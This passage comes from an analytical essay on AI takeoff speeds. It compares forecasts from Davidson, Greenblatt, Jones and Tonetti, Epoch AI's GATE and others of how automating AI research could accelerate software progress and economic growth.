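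Davidson and Houlden call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. They also assume that scarce experiments put no ceiling on the pace of research, which is the most favourable end of Davidson's own range. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out the additional chips that a laboratory with such valuable AI would probably keep buying.

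### Greenblatt's six orders of magnitude

In an essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt gives a median estimate of about 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute from software in the first year after AI research is fully automated. That equals five years of progress at 1.2 OOMs a year. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the chance of five years of progress in one year is between 18% and 57%. If the limits to software progress are at the low end of the estimated range, a gain of 6 OOMs would reach them.

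Greenblatt starts from more capable AI than Davidson and Houlden do. His test for full automation is that removing all but five or ten of the people would slow progress by less than 5%. He guesses that a company could then run the equivalent of 20,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed, which is as much labour as a million people. Under Davidson and Houlden's definition, a company with 1,000 researchers would get almost as much, the labour of 900,000 people, but their AI researchers are only as good as the company's average researcher, while each of Greenblatt's is about as good as the tenth-best in the world.

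By his conversion, the company would have 20 million AI researchers after 6 OOMs, each running at 200 times human speed and about six standard deviations better than the best people. He presents the 6 OOMs as his own median estimate, not the output of a model.

### Four orders of magnitude with and without more chips

The orders of magnitude gained by a fully automated laboratory come only after full automation, so they can't help developers reach it. Developers have to cover Davidson's 4 orders of magnitude between partial and full automation with more chips and with better algorithms that people still help to find.

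Suppose algorithms improve sixfold (0.8 OOMs) a year and training compute grows by 0.65 OOMs a year, for a total of 1.45 OOMs a year. In the slower cases below, compute keeps growing by 0.65 OOMs a year for two more years, then its growth drops at once to 0.13 OOMs a year. Algorithmic progress either keeps its pace or slows in the same proportion, as it would in Whitfill and colleagues' model, where it depends on compute for experiments.

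| | Time to gain 4 OOMs | Time to gain 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 2.8 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |
| Both slow | 6 years | 13 years |

Losing the extra training compute delays the 4 orders of magnitude by only about five months. The delay is serious if algorithmic progress also depends on new chips, and the evidence on whether it does is poor. The delay also grows quickly as more orders of magnitude are required.

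The table leaves out any further help from AI. METR's findings suggest a rate of roughly 2 OOMs a year for Anthropic. A company moving at that rate would have gained 4 OOMs by the time the slowdown began. If it needed 6, it would have to gain the last 2 with few new chips.

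## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

Spending on AI chips can't rise much faster than the economy for long, unless AI makes the economy grow faster. The economic feedback loop could do this, because some of the extra output from better AI pays for the chips, data and research that improve AI further. This loop is slower than the software loop, but it isn't limited to a fixed stock of chips. The threshold for the economic loop is explosive growth of the whole economy.

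### Why automation hasn't made growth explode

Machines have been taking over human work for centuries, yet growth in rich countries has stayed fairly constant. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain this with an idea from the economist William Baumol. When machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on work that is still slow and expensive. Each new round of automation raises output, but earlier rounds matter less and less. If the two effects balance, growth stays steady as automation continues.

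Growth is then limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and colleagues put it. Their model also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the research that improves it.

Automating production may matter more for economic growth than automating research. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Fully automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

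### Acceleration in a network of sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two loops in one model. Progress in one sector, such as software research, chip research or the production of ordinary goods, can speed up progress in the others. Better software speeds up chip design, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more spending in every sector.

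A two-sector example shows how this works. The numbers are invented.

| A 1% increase in | Speeds up software progress by | Speeds up chip production by |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| The stock of chips | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Neither sector can sustain acceleration alone, because each sector's internal loop has a strength of 0.6, below the threshold of 1. But if both stocks are 1% higher, progress in each sector is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1% faster, so both growth rates rise.

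The 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of this table of numbers, which Davidson and colleagues call a feedback matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular mix of inputs without changing their proportions. Growth is explosive if the largest one exceeds 1. When the two sectors have equally strong internal loops, it is

internal loop + √(one cross-link × the other).

If better algorithms speed up chip production by only 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the eigenvalue is 0.6 + √(0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.82, and growth slows down. If either cross-link is zero, the other doesn't affect the eigenvalue, however strong it is, because the two no longer form a feedback loop.

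Passing the threshold doesn't mean that anything happens soon. If both sectors start at 10% growth a year and the eigenvalue is 1.1, doubling both stocks raises growth only to 10.7%, and infinite output is

1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 100 years

away. With an eigenvalue of 1.5, it is 20 years away.

### Where the 13% comes from

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson and colleagues report that, given earlier studies' estimates of the returns to research, explosive growth requires AI to automate only 13% of the tasks in every sector. Automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate.

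These percentages look implausibly low. A simplified version of the calculation, which is not the original derivation, gives the same result and shows why they are so low. It treats the amount of AI labour as the product of spending on chips, computing per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that people earn two thirds of all income and that the returns to research effort are 5 for chips, 1 for AI software and one third for the rest of the economy.

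If AI does a share f of chip research, 1% more AI labour adds f% to research effort there. That makes computing per dollar 5f% better, which means 5f% more AI labour. Software research adds another 1 × f%. In ordinary production, 1% more AI labour raises output by two thirds of f%. Part of this goes into more buildings and machines, which raise output further, so the final gain is f%, and that pays for f% more chips. Research in the rest of the economy adds half as much. Growth is explosive if the total is above 1:

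5f + f + f + 0.5f = 7.5f > 1.

This gives f > 13.3%.

Two thirds of the total comes from chip research. Davidson and colleagues write in their summary that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. In the simplified version, automating a chip research task does five times as much as automating one in production and ten times as much as automating one in research in the rest of the economy.

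The same sum shows how steeply growth rises near the threshold. If the human population grows at a steady rate, automation multiplies the long-run growth rate by

(1 − f) ÷ (1 − 7.5f).

Automation multiplies growth by 1.5 at 5% automation, 3.6 at 10% and 8.8 at 12%. Growth doubles at about 7%, close to Davidson and colleagues' figure of 8%.

They also simulate an economy in which AI has fully automated software research but does only 5% of the work in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified sum, full automation of software research contributes 1, which only just reaches the threshold, and the 5% automation elsewhere adds about 0.3, which takes the economy past it.

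Taken literally, the 13% threshold would mean that explosive growth is close. In Davidson's 2023 simulation, AI needs about 3 × 10^31 FLOP of effective compute with 2020 algorithms to be able to perform 13% of cognitive tasks. The frontier systems of 2026 are between 0.1 and 1.9 orders of magnitude short of that. This comparison understates the gap, because the 13% includes physical tasks and counts only tasks that firms have actually automated. But if automating 8% of tasks were enough to double the growth rate, growth should soon be visibly faster, even before AI reaches the 13% threshold.

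### The same loop inside one company

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback into three channels whose strengths add up. The first is the software loop. In the second, better AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data. In the third, the extra output pays for compute to run experiments and AI researchers. They note that "output" can mean that of the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company.

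At a leading AI company, the second channel alone already looks strong enough. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points on the ECI, and the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. Ten times the revenue pays for ten times the chips if the company spends a constant share of revenue on chips and their price doesn't change. This gives the channel a strength of about 1, not counting any help from AI with research.

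That figure is probably too high. Revenue also grew because customers learned what AI could do and because companies built products around it, so better models account for only part of the growth. The loop also works only while the company is small. A small company can increase its revenue tenfold by taking business from others or by persuading firms to spend on AI instead of something else, but the economy as a whole can't grow this way.

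The evidence is very different for the whole economy. For the feedback loop to reach a strength of 1 through training compute alone, each ECI point would have to raise world output by about 15%. World output grows by about 3% a year, and capabilities have typically risen by about 15 ECI points a year. Even if AI were responsible for all economic growth, each point would add only 0.2%, a little over a hundredth of the required increase.

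The economic loops would become much stronger if AI could run the factories as well as the research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips, so the slowest loops are the most likely to sustain it.

### Weak links

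The 13% threshold depends mainly on the assumption, which Davidson and colleagues state, that abundant AI output can make up for scarce human work. In their main model, 1% more AI labour raises output by a fixed percentage, however much AI labour there already is.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume the opposite. In their model every task is essential, and doing more of one can't make up for a lack of another, so the task done worst holds back the rest. Machines can fully replace people within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3 (ρ ≈ −2.3). This is a much tighter bottleneck than the ones Davidson considered for AI laboratories.

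Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's output, and nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy. If half of all labour income pays for cognitive work, then cognitive work is another third of the economy. The table also shows a case in which only 5% of the economy remains outside AI's reach.

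| σ | Infinite software (2%) | Infinite cognitive work (33%) | Infinite output of 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009× | 1.19× | 3.6× |
| 0.5 | 1.02× | 1.5× | 20× |
| 0.75 | 1.06× | 3.4× | 8,000× |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

With σ at 0.3, unlimited cognitive labour would make the economy only about a fifth larger. This estimate somewhat understates the gain because it assumes that displaced workers stay idle. In practice, many would move to the remaining tasks, as they do in Davidson's 2023 simulation, and ease the bottlenecks there.

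Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but researchers still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth accelerates only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

### What the history of automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure these effects in the American economy since 1950. Their main finding is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation helps because it moves tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

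They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks of each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement", and the results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines in the private business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Still, the data are a good reason to believe in weak links. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If abundant machine output could make up for scarce human work as easily as in Davidson and colleagues' main model, and tasks were equally important, the share of income going to the owners of machines would have risen by about as much. That share rose only from 35% to 42%. Tasks became cheap as machines took them over, and most income still went to workers.

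This is also a problem for a threshold as low as 13%, since machines took over almost half of all tasks in 73 years without an explosion in economic growth. AI may be different because, unlike a tractor, it can take part in the research that makes it cheaper.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation also speeds up research. In the first version, AI continues the pattern of the private business sector since 1950. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. They also vary whether machines eventually take over every task or permanently leave 3% to people. These cases are indistinguishable for 75 years, because the last tasks matter only once machines do nearly all the others.

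In the second version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

The two futures differ so much because they are on different sides of a threshold much like Davidson and colleagues'. Jones and Tonetti calculate an overall feedback strength of 0.95 in the first version and 2.06 in the second. The first is barely below the threshold of 1, so a small error in their data could mean that growth explodes in that version too. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though only after a very long time. Weak links mostly affect when growth explodes. The simple formula that gave 100 years in the two-sector example gives about 23 years for the second version, but in the simulation the explosion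 takes about 40.

Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and the numbers have changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier draft in which output would be 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 13% growth by 2040 as the fastest scenario, instead of nearly 10%.

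The Bayesian Investor blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts that AI will advance rapidly but expects its effect on total growth to look modest for years, perhaps a couple of decades. They disagree about how quickly AI will get rid of weak links, not about how weak links work.

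### Can automation outrun the drag?

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, but reply that fast enough automation can offset the drag.

For example, suppose AI does half of all tasks and people do the other half, every task is equally important, and σ is 0.5. If AI labour grows tenfold, output rises from 1 to only 1.8. Another 1% of AI labour then adds 0.09% to output, compared with 0.5% at the start. After another tenfold increase, output is 1.98 and an extra 1% of AI labour adds only 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues call this declining effect "endogenous dampening", and it is enough to stop an explosion.

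Now suppose that, after the first tenfold increase, AI also learns half of the tasks that people were still doing. AI labour has to spread over more tasks, but people can concentrate on half as many and do twice as much of each. Output rises from 1.8 to 4.2, and 1% more AI labour again adds almost 0.5% to output, so learning new tasks has restored nearly all of the loop's strength.

Jones and Tonetti's equations give a rough idea of how fast this has to happen. If the shares of income going to machines and people stay constant, then

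growth in income per person ≈ 0.5% + 1.43 × x,

where x is the yearly percentage by which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. (The 0.5% is how fast people get better at their own tasks, and 1.43 is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3).) Since 1950, x has been about 1.7%. For income to grow by 20% a year, it would have to be almost 14%, so that the human share of tasks halves every five years. For 30% growth, it would have to be about 21%, which means halving every three and a half years.

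Davidson's 2023 median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing 100%. That would be more than fast enough to accelerate economic growth if growth depended only on cognitive tasks, but physical work would then become the weak link. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. More effective compute might let AI design good robots, but someone would still have to build hundreds of millions of them, and people may prefer a human kindergarten teacher at any price.

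The illustration that reaches infinite output in six years leaves out bottlenecks, so it is best read as an estimate of what the feedback could do without them. A separate result shows that fast automation can overcome bottlenecks, but it doesn't establish how fast automation will be.

### Linking effective compute to investment

None of these models derives x from OOMs of compute and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is meant to supply that link. Compute and better algorithms determine what AI can do, which determines how many tasks are automated, and a growth model then calculates output and investment. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, spending follows fixed rules once investors "wake up". In GATE, investment responds to its potential returns, and adjustment costs make a rapid expansion more expensive than a gradual one.

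GATE is meant for comparing scenarios, and Epoch AI put it online so that people can change its assumptions. For example, someone who believes there is a large gap between partial and full automation can see how that gap affects investment and growth. This helps people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Someone who expects AI to automate most work within a decade but expects investors to spend little on chips probably needs to explain one of those beliefs.

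GATE can't resolve the most uncertain inputs. The link from effective compute to the share of tasks automated rests on the same kind of judgement as Davidson's figure of 4 orders of magnitude, and nobody has measured it since. GATE also makes investment depend on future returns, so its results are sensitive to how far ahead investors look and how much they trust the forecast. If investors expand in cautious steps, the economic feedback loop will run more slowly than in the model.

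### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues model a narrow acceleration by separating narrow capability, which AI needs to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so the software loop can accelerate without gains in broad capability.

Better algorithms normally improve both, but their effect on broad capability may shrink. Suppose that whenever algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold, its growth rate rises by 58%, but a given percentage gain in efficiency becomes only half as useful for broad capability. Broad capability then grows at

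1.58 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79

times its previous rate. AI research is accelerating and the improvement that matters to everyone else is slowing down.

This could happen because computers are already better than people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and improving an algorithm is often one of these, unlike nursing or management. Cunningham and colleagues concede that dividing tasks this cleanly is a strong simplification. Mathematics and coding have economic value of their own, and progress there might eventually spill over into messier work.

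If AI's improvements don't extend to a broad range of tasks across the economy, the economic feedback loop stays weak even while laboratories make rapid progress. Economic output then can't fund the next orders of magnitude of compute, so equivalent gains have to come from software alone. Narrow progress adds especially little to growth when other tasks limit output, because AI keeps getting better at tasks that are no longer bottlenecks.

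### AI's effect on output so far

Estimates made in 2024 of AI's effect on growth ranged from negligible to moderate. According to Jones and Tonetti, the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 percentage points. After ten years, the economy would be up to 1% larger than without AI by the first estimate and about 7% larger by the second. Both estimates predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, so they probably apply more to chatbots than to current systems.

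The clearest economic effects are still inside the AI industry. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-evident that AI companies are already using the revenue from better models to buy more chips and data. But much of the investment in chips and data centres is made in the hope of later gains, so it doesn't show that AI has made other industries more productive.

Economic output also doesn't measure some of what AI might achieve. Conversable Economist notes that people discuss jobs and growth far more than possible gains to health, such as faster progress by researchers on diseases like cancer. A cure could be worth a great deal to patients while adding little to measured output.

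The faster of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios fits current growth figures poorly, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual trend. We can't use those figures to tell whether the slower scenario is right, because its growth rate rises by an average of less than a hundredth of a percentage point a year until 2075, which would be impossible to detect in the first few years.

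## Which assumptions change the answer most

In the slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson calculates three values for the time between AI that can automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that can automate all of them.

| Scenario | Gap | Speed | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 OOM | 2 OOMs a year | 6 months |
| Median | 3.5 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs a year | About 3 years |
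| Conservative | 8 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs a year | 16 years |

The longest estimate of the time needed to cross the gap is 32 times the shortest. The size of the gap accounts for a factor of 8, and the speed of progress accounts for a factor of 4. If the gap is fixed at 3.5 orders of magnitude, crossing it takes between 21 months and seven years, depending on the speed.

The plausible range of speeds has since narrowed. Recent estimates run from 1.1 to 1.65 OOMs a year, and METR's findings suggest about 2 for Anthropic. At speeds between 1.1 and 2, a gap of 3.5 OOMs would take 21 months to a little over three years to close. The size of the gap is now a much larger source of uncertainty than the speed, unless a shortage of chips or money brings the speed back down to 0.5 OOMs a year.

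The size of the gap and the speed at which developers cross it are also related. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that if human-level AI is easy to develop, the gap is probably small and developers will also cross it quickly, because they will still have room to increase their share of the world's chips. If a small gap and a high speed each had a 10% chance, they would occur together 1% of the time if they were independent, but 10% of the time if one always came with the other.

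### Which inputs dominate the simulations

Davidson also varied each input of his full simulation from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The total training requirement for full automation had the largest effect on the crossing time, followed by the gap. The next largest effects came from how much researchers get in each other's way as more of them work in parallel, and from the returns to software research. Three inputs ranked lower: how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how strongly the remaining human tasks hold up research, and the extent to which longer thinking can replace training.

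His summary describes how several changes affect the date when AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks, but it doesn't give the size of each effect on the crossing time.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Lower the median training requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP | From 2043 to 2034 |
| Include the help that AI gives before full automation | About 6 years earlier |
| Let longer thinking replace some training | About 5 years earlier |
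| Let algorithms improve faster than one doubling every 2.5 years | 2 to 5 years earlier |
| Let spending on training runs grow faster than Cotra assumed | About 2 years earlier |

By these figures, each extra OOM of training requirement adds about two years, which is too high an estimate for 2026. They are based on algorithmic efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, which is only 0.12 OOMs a year, while later estimates start at around 0.45. If effective compute grows by 1.1 to 1.65 OOMs a year, an OOM takes 7 to 11 months, so an error of 5 OOMs in the requirement moves the date by three to four and a half years instead of almost ten.

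Lowering the requirement by 5 orders of magnitude has less effect on the crossing time. The median falls from 2.9 years to 1.7, but the 80% range still runs from six months to six years. Davidson suspects that he made the inputs too strongly correlated, which would exaggerate the extremes. But his simulations never use a value outside the ranges he chose, which could understate them.

None of the inputs can represent a sudden jump in capability. Davidson tentatively gives a 6% chance that AI makes more than ten years' worth of progress in a single jump around the human level. Mostly for this reason, his own probability of a crossing in under a year is about ten percentage points higher than the simulation's.

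Forecasts based on time horizons depend more on the doubling time than on the required horizon. The AI Futures Project's larger model has many more inputs, and the project's basic sensitivity analysis shows that some matter much more than others. The five main sliders on the model's website control the most influential inputs. Users can also add a gap in effective compute between reaching the required horizon and automating coding. At recent growth rates, each order of magnitude added delays the result by 7 to 11 months.

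### How robust explosive growth is in GATE

In Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE*, the gap mostly determines how fast automation happens. The share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the OOMs of effective compute. With a gap of 4 OOMs, each OOM automates about a quarter of all tasks, and with a gap of 8 OOMs, about an eighth. (This gap starts from the initial level of automation, so it covers more than Davidson's, which starts at 20%.)

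Potlogea and Ho (2025) varied the other assumptions in *AI and explosive growth redux*. With the default settings, economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of them. If the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, the economy reaches the first level after about 1.2 orders of magnitude and the second after about 2 to 2.8. Doubling the gap doubles both distances.

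They expected bottlenecks from unautomated tasks to matter more than they did. The default value of ρ between tasks is −0.65, and much stricter values usually failed to prevent a large acceleration. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles at once:

- AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI never gets beyond 30% of tasks.
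- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

Growth was then 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

This seems to contradict Jones and Tonetti, who find that weak links can keep growth close to normal for decades. Much of the difference comes from the pace of automation. In their slower scenario, automation continues at its historical pace, whereas investors in GATE pay enormous sums to speed it up. In the default simulation, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of its output. The first two obstacles reduce this to about 15%, but actual investment is only approaching 1%. Potlogea and Ho also consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

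A result can hold across many parameter values and still depend on a mistake in the model's structure. GATE doesn't distinguish between methods that do existing tasks more efficiently and methods that make new tasks possible, and it leaves out data. Epoch AI warns that GATE's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones. GATE is also of little use for studying the software loop, because in the model software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000%.

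### Recalculating the 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the software loop becomes self-sustaining only if the uplift from AI grows by 15% per ECI point. So far it has grown by at most 9%. They get the 15% figure by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. The table varies these two inputs and keeps the ECI slope at 6.5. The last column shows the total uplift that AI would have needed to provide over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8.

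| Assumption | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1 | 15% | 12× |
| Low end of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates | 1.2 | 13% | 8× |
| High end of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates | 1.9 | 8% | 3.7× |
| Algorithms gain 3.5× a year | 1.1 | 13% | 9× |
| Algorithms gain 6× a year | 1.6 | 9.4% | 4.5× |
| Algorithms gain 10× a year | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2× |
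| Algorithms gain 3×, research effort grows 5× | 0.7 | 23% | 37× |
| Algorithms gain 10×, research effort grows 5× | 1.4 | 11% | 5.6× |

The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would have been enough in only two of these cases, the one with a return of 1.9 and the one with a tenfold gain from algorithms. For a fourfold uplift to be enough, the return must be at least about 1.8. If research effort triples every year, that means algorithms must improve about sevenfold a year.

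Both favourable cases are weaker than they look. The return of 1.9 comes from measuring research effort by the number of authors. Cunningham and colleagues also include compute, which has probably grown faster than the number of authors, so the return would be lower by their definition.

The tenfold case has a problem with the slope. Multiplying out the condition gives

threshold = growth of research effort ÷ ECI points a year from better algorithms.

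Research effort that triples has a continuous growth rate of ln(3), or 1.10. In the base case, better algorithms add 1.10 × 6.5 ≈ 7.1 points a year, and 1.10 ÷ 7.1 gives the 15%. The index has risen by about 15 points a year in total. If better algorithms were responsible for all of that, the threshold would be

1.10 ÷ 15 ≈ 7%,

the same as in the tenfold case. So 7% is right only if larger training runs added nothing. If training compute also grew 4.5-fold a year, a slope of 6.5 would imply a rise of almost 25 points a year. To match the actual 15, the slope would have to be about 3.9, and the threshold would then be 12%. Anson Ho's observation that capabilities improved for a year without much growth in training compute is some evidence for a number closer to 7%.

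If the staff exaggerated and the uplift was only twofold, each point added about 4%, which is below every threshold in the table.

Faster growth in research effort also makes a self-accelerating loop less likely, because it means the same algorithmic progress took more work. OpenAI's coding agents illustrate how large this effect could be. If a laboratory spent 5% of its research budget on agents and multiplied the agents' compute by 100 in six months, while its other inputs kept tripling every year, its research effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year. The threshold would then rise to 21% if algorithmic efficiency still only tripled each year.

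But algorithms at such a laboratory may also be improving faster, so the rates of algorithmic progress and research effort growth have to come from the same period. Dividing the first by the second gives the true return only when algorithmic progress is steady. If progress is speeding up, it has not yet reached the pace that the growth in research effort can support, and the ratio understates the return. The right threshold for late 2026 could therefore be lower than current data imply. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the return while progress is speeding up as future work.

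### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

The answer depends on what counts as automation. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that some observers see AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. CSET counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation. By that definition, no more compute or algorithmic progress is needed. Someone who defines automation as AI being able to replace every researcher could accept the same evidence and conclude that five more orders of magnitude are needed.

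The return to research, the gap, and how well labour can replace experiments are all questions of fact, but they don't all affect the same threshold. The gap affects when AI can do all the research, while the other two affect whether progress then speeds up or slows down. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that software progress would accelerate, at least at first, after the initial jump from full automation. Someone could accept this estimate and still think full automation is decades away.

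The definition of "full automation" can change the answer as much as the facts do. It could mean replacing an AI company's median employee or replacing its best researchers, and Greenblatt's rough conversion puts 2.5 orders of magnitude between the two. Better data on algorithms or chips wouldn't settle which definition to use.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

In an August 2025 survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts in AI forecasting gave a threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%. Ten "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions on other subjects, gave it 8%. The survey was a small pilot meant to find out where such disagreements come from. A threefold acceleration meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the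 start of 2024.

When the groups assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. This suggests that they had disagreed more about whether AI would become that capable than about what would follow. Assuming better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, barely changed the medians because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

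The experts and superforecasters still disagreed much more about the consequences for society. The survey asked about disasters on the scale of COVID and about world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The difference remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Part of it came from how they read the question, since the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence and the superforecasters were split on whether it did.

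With so few participants, changing one or two answers could have shifted a median noticeably. METR calls the results only suggestive and notes that participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

Effective compute grew by roughly 1 OOM a year in the question's comparison period, so a threefold acceleration means about 6 OOMs in two years. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic implies a pace of about 2 OOMs a year, or 4 OOMs in two years. The last two-year period that counts is 2027 and 2028. If the pace starts that period at 2 OOMs a year and rises steadily, it would have to reach 4 OOMs a year by the end of 2028 to total 6 OOMs.

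The survey's 8% forecast now looks too low because the pace has already increased so much. But the forecast was about how a hypothetical panel of experts would compare the economic value of models, which a benchmark index may not track. The pace also increased before AI could do the tasks that the forecasters had considered informative, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at projects that had taken people months.

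### Measurements that would narrow the range

AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. The table uses the ranges from earlier estimates, and its last row applies GATE's straight line with a gap of 4 orders of magnitude.

| Assumption | Plausible range | Effect on the OOMs needed | Measurement that would narrow it |
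|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for full automation, with 2020 algorithms | 10^31 to 10^36 FLOP | Up to 5 more before full automation | Share of research tasks AI can do at several known levels of effective compute |
| Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | 1 to 8 OOMs | Up to 7 more between partial and full automation | Effective compute at which AI reaches 20%, 50% and 80% of the same tasks |
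| Yearly gain from algorithms since 2020 | 3× to 10× | About 3 fewer remaining at the higher rate | Training compute of models released since 2024 |
| Longer thinking in place of training | Worth 1 to 3 OOMs | 1 to 3 fewer before full automation | Success on long research tasks with 10 and 100 times as much thinking |
| Skill required of an automated researcher | Median employee to the few best | About 2.5 more for the best | None, because this is a choice of definition |
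| Extra research effort per ECI point | 2% to 9% so far | Unknown number before the loop sustains itself | Productivity of teams that receive a better model at random |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | If r stays below 1, no number makes the software loop sustain itself | Growth of each research input, and algorithmic gains at several scales |
| Substitution of labour for experiments, ρ | −0.4 to 0 | With r at 1, software gains 0.75 before progress returns to its old pace, or has no fixed ceiling | Progress of teams with 100 times as many AI agents and the same compute for experiments |
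| Substitution between tasks in the economy, σ | 0.3 to 1 | From about 0.5 to nearly 4 before explosive growth | Use of AI on individual tasks, linked to firms' output |
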